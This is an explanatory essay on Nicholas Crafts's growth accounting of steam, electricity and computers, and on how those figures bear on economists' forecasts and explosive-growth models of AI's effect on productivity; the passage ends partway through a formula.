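# Crafts's growth accounting of steam and electricity, and the case for explosive growth from AI

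## How did Crafts measure what steam added to growth, and what did he find?

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured how much steam, electricity and computers each added to yearly economic growth. He found that steam and electricity added fractions of a percentage point, decades after their invention. Other writers, including Tom Davidson and the pair Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have built models in which artificial intelligence (AI) raises the growth of world output to 30% a year or more. Sceptics cite Crafts's figures against those models as evidence that even major inventions raised growth slowly and modestly.

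Economists call steam, electricity and ICT (information and communications technology, meaning computers, software and telecoms equipment) general-purpose technologies because they keep improving, spread to many uses and prompt further inventions. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and over the next century steam came to drive pumps, mills, trains and ships. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) estimated when steam began to raise British productivity, and by how much.

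### Growth accounting

His technique, growth accounting, splits measured growth into a part due to more capital, a part due to more labour, and a residual. It starts from an equation that relates an economy's output *Y* to its capital *K* and its labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

The term *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), which means output per unit of all inputs combined. It rises when the same machines and the same workers turn out more. Rewritten in growth rates, the equation becomes:

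growth of output = (capital's income share × growth of capital) + (labour's income share × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

An input's income share is the fraction of national income that goes to it. The share can serve as a weight because, under competition, the owner of a machine earns roughly what the machine adds to output. If capital earns 40% of national income, then 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4%. Economists don't observe TFP growth directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Between 1831 and 1873, British GDP grew by 2.4% a year. Capital accounted for 0.90 percentage points and labour for 0.75, which leaves 0.75 for TFP.

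Crafts wanted to explain labour productivity, or output per worker, so he put everything in per-worker terms. Growth in labour productivity then comes from TFP growth and capital deepening, which is growth in capital per worker.

None of this isolates a particular invention. For that Crafts borrowed an extension that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had applied to computers in 2000. They separated computer capital from all other capital, and TFP growth in the industries making computers from TFP growth elsewhere. With steam in place of computers, the formula is:

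steam's contribution = (income share of steam capital × growth of steam capital per worker) + (output share of the steam sector × TFP growth in that sector)

The output share, also called a Domar weight, is a sector's gross output divided by GDP. Crafts and Woltjer (2021) recount in *Growth accounting in economic history* that Evsey Domar showed it is the correct weight for a sector's TFP growth. Output shares across a whole economy add up to more than one because sectors sell to each other as well as to final buyers.

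### A worked case: stationary engines, 1870–1910

Stationary steam engines drove mills, mines and pumps. Between 1870 and 1910, the steam horsepower available to each British worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines' share of income was about 2.2%. Multiplying the two gives a capital-deepening contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year.

The TFP term is harder to measure because no one kept accounts for a "steam-power industry". Crafts estimated it from the cost of steam power. If input prices hold steady, the cost of a horsepower can fall only when engineers get more power from the same inputs, so the cost falls at the same rate as TFP grows. At constant prices, a horsepower cost its user £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, a fall of 1.7% a year.

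To convert this into a contribution to national growth, he used the social saving, which Robert Fogel devised in the 1960s to study American railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it as the extra amount society would have to pay to produce its present output with the previous technology. Each horsepower in 1910 cost £3.9 less than it would have in 1870. Over 9.659 million horsepower, the saving came to £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is 0.05 percentage points a year when spread across forty years. Together with the capital-deepening term, stationary engines added 0.14 points a year to the growth of output per worker.

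Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, derived why a cost saving can stand in for "output share times TFP growth". As a fraction of GDP, the social saving equals the proportional rise in a sector's TFP multiplied by the sector's output share. The two measures agree for 1910. At £4.0 per horsepower, users spent about £38.6 million on steam power, or 1.9% of GDP. TFP in steam power had risen by about 97.5% since 1870, and 97.5% of 1.9% is a little over 1.8%, which matches the social saving.

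If anything, this procedure overstates the gain from steam. It values all the power Britain used in 1910 at the old cost, although people would have used less at that cost. Leunig calculates that when a price halves and demand responds in proportion to price, the true gain to users is 69% of the social saving. On that assumption, the gain from steam falls from 1.84% of GDP to about 1.3%.

### The totals

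Crafts repeated the calculation for railways and steamships, then added the contributions together. The table shows his results for British labour productivity growth, in percentage points per year.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
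| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Some sources cite lower figures for the decades after 1850. These come from the working-paper version, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), in which Crafts had not yet counted steamships.

The railway row shows that capital can grow very fast and still add little to economic growth when the sector is small. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, but railway profits averaged only 0.6% of GDP, so capital deepening contributed just 0.14 percentage points (22.8 × 0.006). In 1870–1910 the profit share was higher, at 2.7%, but Britain had already built most of its network. Railway capital per worker was growing by only 0.4% a year, and the contribution from capital deepening fell to 0.01 points. Railways contributed most in 1850–70, when their share of the economy was already substantial and both investment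 and TFP were still growing quickly.

Whether 0.41 points a year is small depends on the comparison. Crafts compared it with the contribution of computers in the late twentieth century, which was larger every year even before the boom of the 1990s. Steam looks more important when compared with British growth at the time. Crafts's growth accounts imply that output per worker rose by roughly 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. Crafts and Woltjer, who restate the steam estimates for longer periods, put steam's contribution at 0.30 points a year for 1830–70, or about a quarter of the total. That is a large share for one technology in a slowly growing economy. Crafts concluded that steam's impact was never large enough to dominate, and his figures support this.

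There is much less room for argument about the classic years of the industrial revolution. Output per worker grew by about 0.3% a year from 1800 to 1830, and steam contributed 0.02 percentage points of that.

### Why steam took so long

Steam spread slowly because early engines burned so much coal. A Newcomen engine, the type used before Watt's, needed about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's needed 12.5 pounds, but that still confined steam mostly to places where coal was cheap or the work was valuable. According to the historian John Kanefsky, whose count Crafts used, Britain had 35,000 horsepower from steam in 1800 and 120,000 from water. Steam did not catch up until 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. Steam engines then made up about 1.5% of the nation's capital stock.

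Steam power did not get cheaper in those decades either. A horsepower in a Manchester mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Since other prices were falling, these costs, taken at face value, would imply that TFP in steam power fell. Crafts thought this unlikely, so he assumed no progress in Lancashire and counted only the coal that engineers in Cornwall had learned to save, worth £84,300 a year by the early 1830s.

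Cornish engineers had found that the way to improve steam engines was to use high-pressure steam. Coal was expensive in Cornwall and the tin mines needed pumping, so saving fuel was worthwhile. Lancashire's textile mills kept Watt's low-pressure design, even though the Cornish engine's superior fuel efficiency was widely discussed from the start, as Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) note in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*. Crafts attributes this to the mills' cheap coal, their need for very steady power, and the higher cost of installing Cornish engines. High pressure became profitable in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. It spread after 1850, by which time physicists had also worked out why it saved fuel. Coal use fell to 5 pounds per horsepower-hour in the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early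 twentieth. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £13.4 in 1850 to £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910.

Steam took even longer to spread in shipping, because a steamer carries its own fuel and every ton of coal displaces a ton of cargo. The first continuous steam crossing of the Atlantic, in 1838, used engines that burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. In 1870 steam voyages were still uneconomical beyond about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s better engines and cheap steel hulls had made steam economical on the routes to the Far East and California.

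Even where steam was economical, it did not reach every part of the economy. Mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power in 1870, and Crafts described agriculture and services other than transport as virtually untouched. He estimated that steam's main effect on productivity came about eighty years after Watt's engine.

### Limits of the method, and later challenges

Growth accounting measures what a technology contributed to growth, not how much slower growth would have been without it. If no one had built railways, investors would have put the money into something else, perhaps canals, and earned a return on that. Fogel therefore concluded that only the TFP term should be credited to the technology. Counting only that term cuts steam's contribution by about half, to 0.21 percentage points a year in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. Crafts replied that readers who agree with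 Fogel can subtract the capital term themselves, and that his own main conclusions would not change. His reply is fair, because the subtraction makes steam's contribution even smaller and doesn't change when it peaked. In his 2002 draft, he guessed that many economists would place the truth between the two measures.

Growth accounting can also err in the other direction, because it counts investments that a new technology makes worthwhile under "other capital". Crafts and Woltjer regard this interdependence between technology and investment as a deep problem for any attempt to identify the sources of growth. They also warn against treating TFP as a pure measure of technology, since the residual includes economies of scale, better allocation of resources and measurement errors. It can understate technical progress where inventions save labour and the elasticity of substitution (how easily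 capital can replace labour) is below one. The economy-wide residual is also very sensitive to the output data. An early estimate put British TFP growth in 1800–30 at 1.45% a year, and later revisions, mainly to GDP, cut it to 0.37%. The steam figures are less sensitive to such revisions because Crafts calculated them from horsepower, costs and receipts rather than from the residual.

Crafts left out spillovers, which are productivity gains among a technology's users that its price and income share do not capture. For example, a factory might run better after its owner rearranges it around a new engine. There is no agreed way to measure these gains. Crafts thought they were negligible before 1850, because the great textile inventions were first developed for other sources of power, and canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial centres before the railways arrived.

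Crafts was less sure about the period after 1850. He pointed to the Corliss engine, which had better valves, used less fuel and delivered power smoothly. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001), in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, matched the locations of Corliss engines and waterwheels in the United States and found that the engine helped move industry out of the countryside and into large cities, where firms gain from being close together. Britain got its first Corliss engine in 1861. Crafts argued that such spillovers would strengthen his finding about timing, since they came late. He is right about the timing, but steam's contribution could still be larger than the table shows, by an amount nobody has measured.

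Steam engines also lack quality-adjusted prices. Statisticians publish price indices for computers that account for improvements in the machines each year, and these raise the measured growth of computer capital. For steam, Crafts counted horsepower, which measures the main thing buyers wanted from an engine. From 1850 he used "indicated" horsepower, an engine's actual output, because the older "nominal" rating depended on cylinder size and understated what high-pressure engines could do. The lack of quality-adjusted prices for steam matters mostly when comparing it with computers. Crafts estimated that such prices add a little under 0.1 points a year to each of the two terms for computers.

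Economic historians have since challenged the steam estimates on other grounds. Leunig's *Time is Money* (2006) valued the time that railways saved passengers in England and Wales, which the study behind Crafts's early railway figures had ignored. Leunig argued that most third-class travellers would otherwise have walked. He estimated that by 1912 the social saving from passenger travel had reached 14% of national income, 10 points from time and 4 from cheaper fares, and that railways accounted for about a sixth of all productivity growth over the period. But he also found that earlier work had greatly exaggerated the cost of travelling by private carriage, and his total for 1865, including time, is a third lower than the earlier figure. Much of the time saved was also leisure, which people value but which does not enter GDP.

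The most direct challenge concerns the number of engines. Kanefsky had relied in part on the government's Factory Returns. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, tested these against his own census of stationary engines in Suffolk, a farming county, which he compiled from makers' registers, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. The official return for 1870 listed 1,792 horsepower in use there, but Bottomley found 3,618 in the same industries and more than 5,100 in the whole county. Flour mills were the largest omission. Extended to the whole country, his results imply about 3.3 million horsepower of steam capacity in 1870, 60% above Kanefsky's figure, and at least twice as much in manufacturing as historians had believed.

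A correction of that size matters, but it does not overturn Crafts's result. If his income share and social saving for stationary engines in 1850–70 both rose by the full 60%, the engines' contribution would go from 0.12 to about 0.19 percentage points a year, and the total for steam from 0.41 to about 0.48. The timing might also shift. Steam power in Suffolk began to double every six or seven years from the late 1830s, before high-pressure engines were common, and Bottomley attributes this to better coastal shipping, which made coal cheaper. This weakens Crafts's emphasis on high pressure as the cause of steam's take-off. It does not move the take-off back before 1830, at least in Suffolk, which had only sixteen documented engines as late as 1837. Bottomley grants that evidence from Suffolk is less informative about early industrial regions such as Lancashire.

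He also objects to the idea that steam always had a substitute. A good waterwheel gave about 40 horsepower, while London's four sewage pumping stations needed 2,528, on sites with no suitable rivers. In the market town of Bury St Edmunds, engineers judged that the river could not drive even the water-supply pump, which needed about 8 horsepower. This criticism applies most to an earlier historian, Nick von Tunzelmann, who estimated that water and wind could have replaced every steam engine in 1800 at a cost of 0.2% of national income. Crafts's calculation for stationary engines compares newer steam engines with older ones, not with waterwheels. But it values every horsepower by the fall in its cost, so pumping away a town's sewage for the first time counts for no more than replacing a mill's engine with a better one. Bottomley has not estimated how much such new uses added to growth, and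 neither has anyone else.

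## Did electricity and computers follow the same pattern, and what did Crafts expect of AI?

Like steam, electricity made a modest contribution to growth after a long delay. The contribution from computers came sooner and was larger.

### Two estimates for electricity

Thomas Edison began distributing electric power in New York in 1882, but the big gains in American factories came about forty years later. Many early electrified factories kept the layout of the steam age, in which one large engine turned long shafts and belts carried the power to the machines. In the 1920s manufacturers widely adopted unit drive, which gives each machine its own electric motor. They could then arrange machines to suit the flow of materials and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Economists count these gains as spillovers because the price of a motor did not reflect them.

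In the first of two estimates, Crafts (2001, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*) calculated that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth in 1899–1929 and 0.98 points in 1919–29. Spillovers made up 0.7 of the 0.98 points. He derived the 0.7 from the work of Paul David and Gavin Wright, who compared industries and found that TFP growth sped up more where unit drive spread further. Their results implied that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of GDP, so this added 0.7 points for the whole economy. Crafts assumed no spillovers before 1919 or outside manufacturing.

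Twenty years later Crafts and Woltjer published much lower figures, based on their 2019 work with Gerben Bakker. They put electricity's contribution at 0.10 points a year in 1899–1919, 0.14 in 1919–29 (or 0.37 with spillovers) and 0.20 in 1929–41. With spillovers, the average for 1899–1929 was 0.19 points, a third of the first estimate. The table compares the two estimates for 1919–29, in percentage points per year.

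| | 2001 estimate | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| TFP growth in making electricity and equipment | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Spillovers | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Total | 0.98 | 0.37 |

Spillovers account for about three-quarters of the fall. Both spillover estimates come from regressions across manufacturing industries, and they differ by a factor of three, which shows roughly how uncertain such figures are.

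The rest of the fall comes from the capital term. In 2001 Crafts counted both the power companies' own plant, which contributed 0.18 points, and electrical equipment elsewhere, which contributed 0.05. Crafts and Woltjer describe their term as capital deepening from the use of the technology. If that excludes power stations and cables, the two estimates nearly agree on the contribution of the remaining capital. The earlier figures also used growth in total capital, while the later ones use growth in capital per worker, which is slower when the workforce is growing.

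Because the historical data were poor, Crafts had deliberately aimed for upper bounds where he could. For example, he applied electrical equipment's share of the capital stock in 1925 to the whole period from 1899, when the true share was much smaller. The later figures are therefore the better guide, although Crafts and Woltjer call them tentative because improvements in the quality of electrical equipment are hard to measure. They doubt that better price data would bring electricity's contribution anywhere near that of ICT.

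It is less clear whether electricity had spillovers outside the United States. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compiled figures on electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. They found no general boost to productivity as electricity spread. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity use and labour productivity was moderate at best.

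That is a reason not to treat America in the 1920s as typical. But by the mid-1930s the other four countries used only about as much electricity per worker as American factories had used in 1920, when the American surge was just beginning, so the data may stop too early to show a similar surge elsewhere. Cheap power helped the Americans, since British manufacturers paid about 50% more per unit in 1935. David and Wright also attributed part of the 1920s surge to new limits on immigration, which restricted the supply of labour. If those limits pushed factories to modernise, electric motors explain less of the surge.

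### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet growth in output per hour had fallen from 2.7% a year in 1950–74 to 1.3% in 1974–90. Economists called this the Solow paradox and proposed many explanations.

Crafts thought the paradox came from expecting too much too soon. Using estimates by Oliner and Sichel, he pointed out that ICT had already added 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth in 1974–90. This was more than steam had ever added in Britain, and at least comparable with electricity's contribution, even on his high early estimate of it.

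He explains the modest early effect with the same arithmetic he uses for the railways' low contribution in the 1830s and 1840s. The stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year in 1974–90, but hardware earned only 1.0% of national income, and the product of the two is a contribution of 0.29 percentage points. In 1996–2000 the stock grew by 35.9% a year and the income share had reached 1.8%, so the contribution more than doubled to 0.65 points.

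Later estimates by Crafts and Woltjer strengthen his case. In them, ICT contributed a total of 0.77 points a year in 1974–95, 1.50 in 1995–2004 and 0.64 in 2004–12. Some of the gap between ICT and electricity comes from the quality-adjusted prices used for computers, to which Crafts attributed about 0.2 points. Subtracting that still leaves ICT with 0.57 points in 1974–95, three times the revised average for electricity in 1899–1929.

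Crafts granted that Solow had a point about spillovers. Kevin Stiroh studied American industries and found no clear evidence that investment in computers raised TFP growth between 1974 and 1991. The official statistics also missed part of ICT's contribution. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, note that the American national accounts did not count software as investment until 1999.

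This is consistent with the slowdown that Solow described. Growth in the whole economy can fall even while a technology adds more than half a percentage point a year, if progress elsewhere weakens enough, and that is roughly what happened. Industries producing ICT supplied 54% of American TFP growth between 1974 and 2012, partly because TFP grew so slowly in the rest of the economy.

The delays also got shorter. Steam had its peak effect nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent, and electricity about forty years after Edison's first power network. Crafts and Woltjer date microchip technology to 1959 and describe ICT's contribution by the late 1980s as already "stunning" by earlier standards. These intervals depend on the starting date. Counting from the first electronic computers, built in the 1940s, would add more than a decade to ICT's delay, but it would still be much shorter than steam's.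 ICT also improved much faster than steam. The quality-adjusted price of computers fell by about 20% a year, whereas steam power got cheaper only very slowly before 1850.

### What Crafts expected of AI

In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts concluded that steam, electricity and ICT all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), which summarises the article and quotes him at length, attributes the lag to engineers improving a technology in small steps, equipment of a given quality getting cheaper only gradually, and firms needing time to reorganise. Crafts thought it "quite plausible" that AI would follow the same course.

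He nevertheless expected AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity had. He argued that Western societies had become better at exploiting new technology because they had stronger science, more research spending and more sophisticated capital markets, and he took the speed of ICT's impact as evidence of this. He also thought machine learning should advance rapidly because its systems are designed to improve themselves. In 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, he thought AI was early in its lifetime and expected it to have a significant effect on productivity in the "not-too-distant future".

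Crafts named relief from the productivity slowdown of the time as the benefit of AI. He also warned that optimism about AI was no reason to neglect other influences on productivity, such as weakening competition in the United States.

Crafts rejected the idea that the first industrial revolution shows what a general-purpose technology does to workers. Wages grew slowly for a long time, but he attributed this to slow productivity growth, not to machines putting people out of work. Steam raised productivity only at the end of that period. Some kinds of work declined, while industry and growing cities created new occupations. He concluded that governments should help workers move between jobs.

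He also argued that AI may be a method of invention, a technology that makes research more productive. In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied a similar phrase to hybrid corn, because it gave breeders a way to develop superior corn for each locality. Hybrid corn had few uses outside farming, which shows that a method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies, used in many industries, but they did not directly make research more productive. According to Bontadini and colleagues, Crafts classed ICT and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, as both general-purpose technologies and methods of invention.

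A general-purpose technology makes production more efficient in many industries, while a method of invention can raise the rate at which new technologies of every kind arrive. Crafts thought the essence of the first industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which did little for productivity in the short run but increased technological progress in the long run. He thought AI, as another such method, might be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, also argue that general-purpose technologies and methods of invention have long-lasting effects on growth, whereas the effect of some other innovations fades once everyone has adopted them.

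Crafts's steam figures therefore cannot measure how much a method of invention adds to growth. If a new way of inventing had led to better looms or steel, growth accounting would have counted the gains under textiles and steelmaking.

ICT is a better test. If computers made research more productive, TFP growth should have risen across many industries. But outside the industries producing ICT, it was weak for most of the four decades after 1974, apart from a surge in the late 1990s, and ICT's own contribution fell by more than half after 2004. Research might have slowed even more without computers, but a technology described as a method of invention will not necessarily speed up growth.

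### Growth accounting applied to AI

Bontadini and colleagues have extended growth accounting to treat AI as a method of invention. They divide the economy into two sectors. The upstream sector produces commercial knowledge, such as software, product designs, research and marketing. It includes a bank's own programmers as well as software companies. The downstream sector combines this knowledge with labour, machines and buildings to produce everything else. A company that writes facial recognition software is upstream, and an airport that uses it for security is downstream.

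AI can raise output per worker in two ways in this framework. The production effect occurs when programmers produce more software from the same inputs, which raises TFP upstream and benefits the economy in proportion to the size of the upstream sector. The use effect occurs when firms throughout the economy then equip their workers with more and better software, which is capital deepening. AI acts as a method of invention because upstream firms use software to produce more software and other knowledge.

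By this method, software accounts for half of recent American labour productivity growth. Labour productivity grew by 0.8% a year in 2012–17 and by 2.0% in 2017–24, and software contributed 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points of that, so it also accounts for half of the acceleration. In 2017–24, the software industries made up about 6% of the business economy and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year, so the production of software added nearly 0.4 points a year. Software capital per worker grew by almost 10% a year and earned about 7% of income, so the use of software added nearly 0.7 points. Oliner and Sichel found that the use of software added 0.27 points a year in the late 1990s.

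How much of this is due to AI is another matter. Bontadini and colleagues present the figures as a sign that AI has already affected American productivity, but they acknowledge that a definitive answer needs further research. There are good reasons for doubt:

- Software accounted for half of productivity growth in 2012–17 as well, before large language models existed in their present form. Its contribution grew, but its share did not.
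- The second period starts in 2017, when researchers at Google published the design that underlies today's language models. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so most of the growth came before firms could use such a product, although they did use earlier kinds of machine learning.
- "Software" covers accounting packages and cloud storage as well as AI, and the industry data even include newspaper publishers.
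- American statisticians introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services, with data starting in 2016. That change raises the measured output of the software industries, so it may explain part of their apparent acceleration.

The half-share is best read as an upper limit on AI's contribution through software up to 2024, and the true figure was probably well below it. The half-share also predates the far more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

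The same uncertainty carries over to their projection of AI's long-run effect. They calculate it as:

gain in labour productivity growth = (upstream output share × productivity advantage) + (income share of knowledge capital ÷ labour's income share × productivity advantage)

The productivity advantage is the extra TFP growth that AI brings upstream compared with the rest of the economy. The first term is the production effect and the second is the use effect. Dividing by labour's income share accounts for the further investment that higher productivity makes worthwhile.

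For the United States, they assume that the upstream sector's output share and the income share of knowledge capital are both 15%, that labour earns 60% of income and that the advantage is 2.5 points. The production effect is then 0.15 × 2.5, or 0.38 points, and the use effect is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 × 2.5, or 0.63 points. Together the two effects add 1 point a year to labour productivity growth. For Europe, they assume shares of 10% and an advantage of 1 point, which gives about 0.3 points a year.

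TFP in the American software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase of 2.6 points to generative AI and round it down to get the American advantage of 2.5 points. If AI caused only 1 point of the increase, the projected gain falls from 1 point a year to 0.4. Across the assumptions they consider, the gain ranges from 0.07 to 2 points a year.

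Even their central estimate for the United States is more than twice what steam added at its peak, mainly because they start with a large sector. Software production is about 4% of GDP in some economies, and investment in all commercial knowledge is 10 to 15%. They contrast this with steam-engine production, which they say reached 4% of GDP only by the 1860s. That figure must include railway passenger and freight services, because British users spent only 1.9% of GDP on power from stationary engines as late as 1910. Excluding the railways, steam started from an even smaller base than they suggest.

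But Bontadini and colleagues are comparing steam with all software, not with AI. The equivalent for steam would be to start with all of Britain's power supply in 1760, including waterwheels and windmills. The comparison works only if AI quickly improves most software and most other knowledge work. They think it can, because firms can get AI through software and internet connections they already have, whereas steam needed new railway lines and ports. That is a plausible reason to expect a shorter delay, and it is consistent with Crafts's view. They accept that the gains could shrink if AI masters the easiest tasks first.

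For most other forecasts, economists estimate what fraction of tasks AI can affect, how many of those tasks firms will find it profitable to automate, and how much automating them will save. If AI affects 30% of tasks, and firms automate a fifth of those and cut their cost by 30%, the total saving is 1.8%, or 0.18 percentage points a year over ten years. These forecasts range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.12 points a year to 3.5 points in a study by the consultancy McKinsey. They differ because economists assume different values for the inputs, none of which is yet well measured.

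Bontadini and colleagues expect more from AI than Acemoglu does because they include its effect on the production of knowledge. Like him, though, they set aside the possibility that AI changes how science is done. They also assume a value for the upstream productivity advantage and hold it constant, so in their projection faster invention never speeds up invention further.

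## How do the explosive-growth models reach 30% a year?

Models of explosive growth include the feedback that Bontadini and colleagues left out. Extra output pays for more machines, more AI and more research, which raise output again. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries, growing by more than 30% a year. At that rate the world economy, which now grows by about 3% a year, would double in under three years.

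### Davidson's argument from long-run growth

Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, began with two conflicting trends. American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, but over a much longer period growth has accelerated. World output grew by roughly 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% a year in 1900. That tenfold increase took a few hundred years, whereas the previous one, from 0.03% to 0.3%, took thousands. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30% a year.

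He explains the acceleration by a feedback loop. For most of history, more output meant more food, which fed more people. More people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Labour was what growth theory calls an accumulable input, one whose quantity rises when output rises. Capital and technology were too.

The loop speeds up because any number of people can use the same idea. A country that doubled its factories and workers could double its output with the designs it already had. If its larger population also came up with better designs, output would more than double. Growth then keeps accelerating, unless new ideas very quickly become harder to find.

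Besides the growth figures, some evidence for this feedback loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. But five regions are a small sample, and the ancient output data are so poor that they also fit a different history, in which growth was slow and steady until 1500 and then rose once, over several centuries. Davidson thinks the feedback loop was probably important but not the only cause of the acceleration.

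The demographic transition broke the loop around 1880. In richer countries, families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so more output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Davidson attributes the steady growth since then to a rising number of researchers, which offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He gives this explanation a probability of about 75%. It implies that, without advanced AI, growth will slow this century as population growth slows.

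In the growth models, the demographic transition matters more than ideas becoming harder to find in explaining why growth stopped accelerating. Estimates from twentieth-century data show much steeper diminishing returns to research than estimates covering the past 10,000 years. Davidson put both kinds of estimate into the models and found that, with either one, growth accelerates if population responds to output and stays steady if it does not. He remains unsure what happened in history.

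AI that could do a worker's job for less than the worker's wage would restore the loop, because firms could use output to buy more labour. More ideas would lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson thinks AI would not have to replace people perfectly, but it would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in research and in adopting new technologies as well as in production. Automating a fixed set of tasks would raise growth only temporarily.

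He put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, by combining a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a probability of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does. Elsewhere in the same work he gives about 30% for explosive growth by 2100, so the 10% is best read as a lower bound. The economists in a survey he cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that GDP per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI. Progress in AI since 2021 is evidence about whether such AI will arrive, but not about how it would affect growth.

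### A minimal model

Three equations capture the core of the argument:

*Y* = *A* × *X*^(1−b) × *F*^b

d*X*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^φ × *X*^λ

*Y* is output and *A* is technology, or TFP. *X* is all the inputs that investment can increase, including machines, buildings and AI labour. *F* is the inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land and work that only people can do, and *b* is *F*'s share of income. In the second equation, which omits depreciation for simplicity, the economy invests a share *s* of its output in *X* each year.

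The third equation describes research, and the constant *c* sets its pace. The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when research gets more resources. If λ is 1, doubling the resources doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and a negative value means each discovery makes the next one harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated from American data that φ is about −2 when λ is 1. With those values, every time technology doubles, research needs eight times the resources to keep technology growing at the same rate.

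Dividing the second equation by *X* and the third by *A* gives the two growth rates:

growth of *X* = *s* × *A* × (*F* ÷ *X*)^b

growth of *A* = *c* × *X*^λ ÷ *A*^(1−φ)

The growth of *X* speeds up if *A* is growing more than *b* times as fast as *X*. The growth of *A* speeds up if *A* is growing less than λ ÷ (1−φ) times as fast as *X*. Both can happen together only if *b* is smaller than λ ÷ (1−φ), which rearranges to:

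λ > *b*(1−φ)

When φ is below 1 and λ is greater than *b*(1−φ), the ratio of the two growth rates settles at a value where both keep rising, so growth accelerates without limit. If λ is smaller than that, both rates fall.

With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the condition is that *b* is below one third. Today's economy doesn't meet it, because human labour earns about 60% of income and investment cannot produce more people, so *b* is about 0.6. Growth has continued because the population grew. If AI replaced nearly all human labour, *F* would shrink to land and natural resources. Davidson assumes a share of 0.1 for these, which is well below one third.

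The published conditions are nearly the same as the one above. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) write theirs as λ/φ + β > 1. Their β is 1 − *b*, and their φ is what is written above as 1 − φ, so their condition matches exactly. They take λ/φ to be 0.32, also from Bloom and colleagues, so *b* must be below 0.32. Davidson writes ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ, where α and β are the shares of accumulable inputs in production and in research, and η, which he sets to 1, is the effect of technology on output. In his version, fixed inputs limit research as well as production, so the threshold is stricter. Accumulable inputs must have a share above 0.75 in both, compared with capital's 0.4 today.

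An economy that passes the threshold may still take a long time to reach 30% growth. With *b* at 0.1, an economy that started at 3% annual growth on the model's long-run path would need about 200 years. To get there within 30 years, it would have to start at about 13%. Davidson writes that explosive growth would follow within a few decades of crossing such a threshold. With these values, that is true only if growth jumps first, which cheap AI labour could cause.

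### Growth from cheap AI labour alone

Extra capital adds less and less output when the number of workers is fixed. Davidson gives the example of laptops, which stop raising output once nobody is left to use them. If machines can also do the work, the economy can keep expanding by building more of them, even if research goes no faster.

One of his models shows how large the effect could be. In it, equipment improves at a constant rate, the number of workers is fixed, and:

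growth of output = capital's share × rate of improvement ÷ (1 − capital's share)

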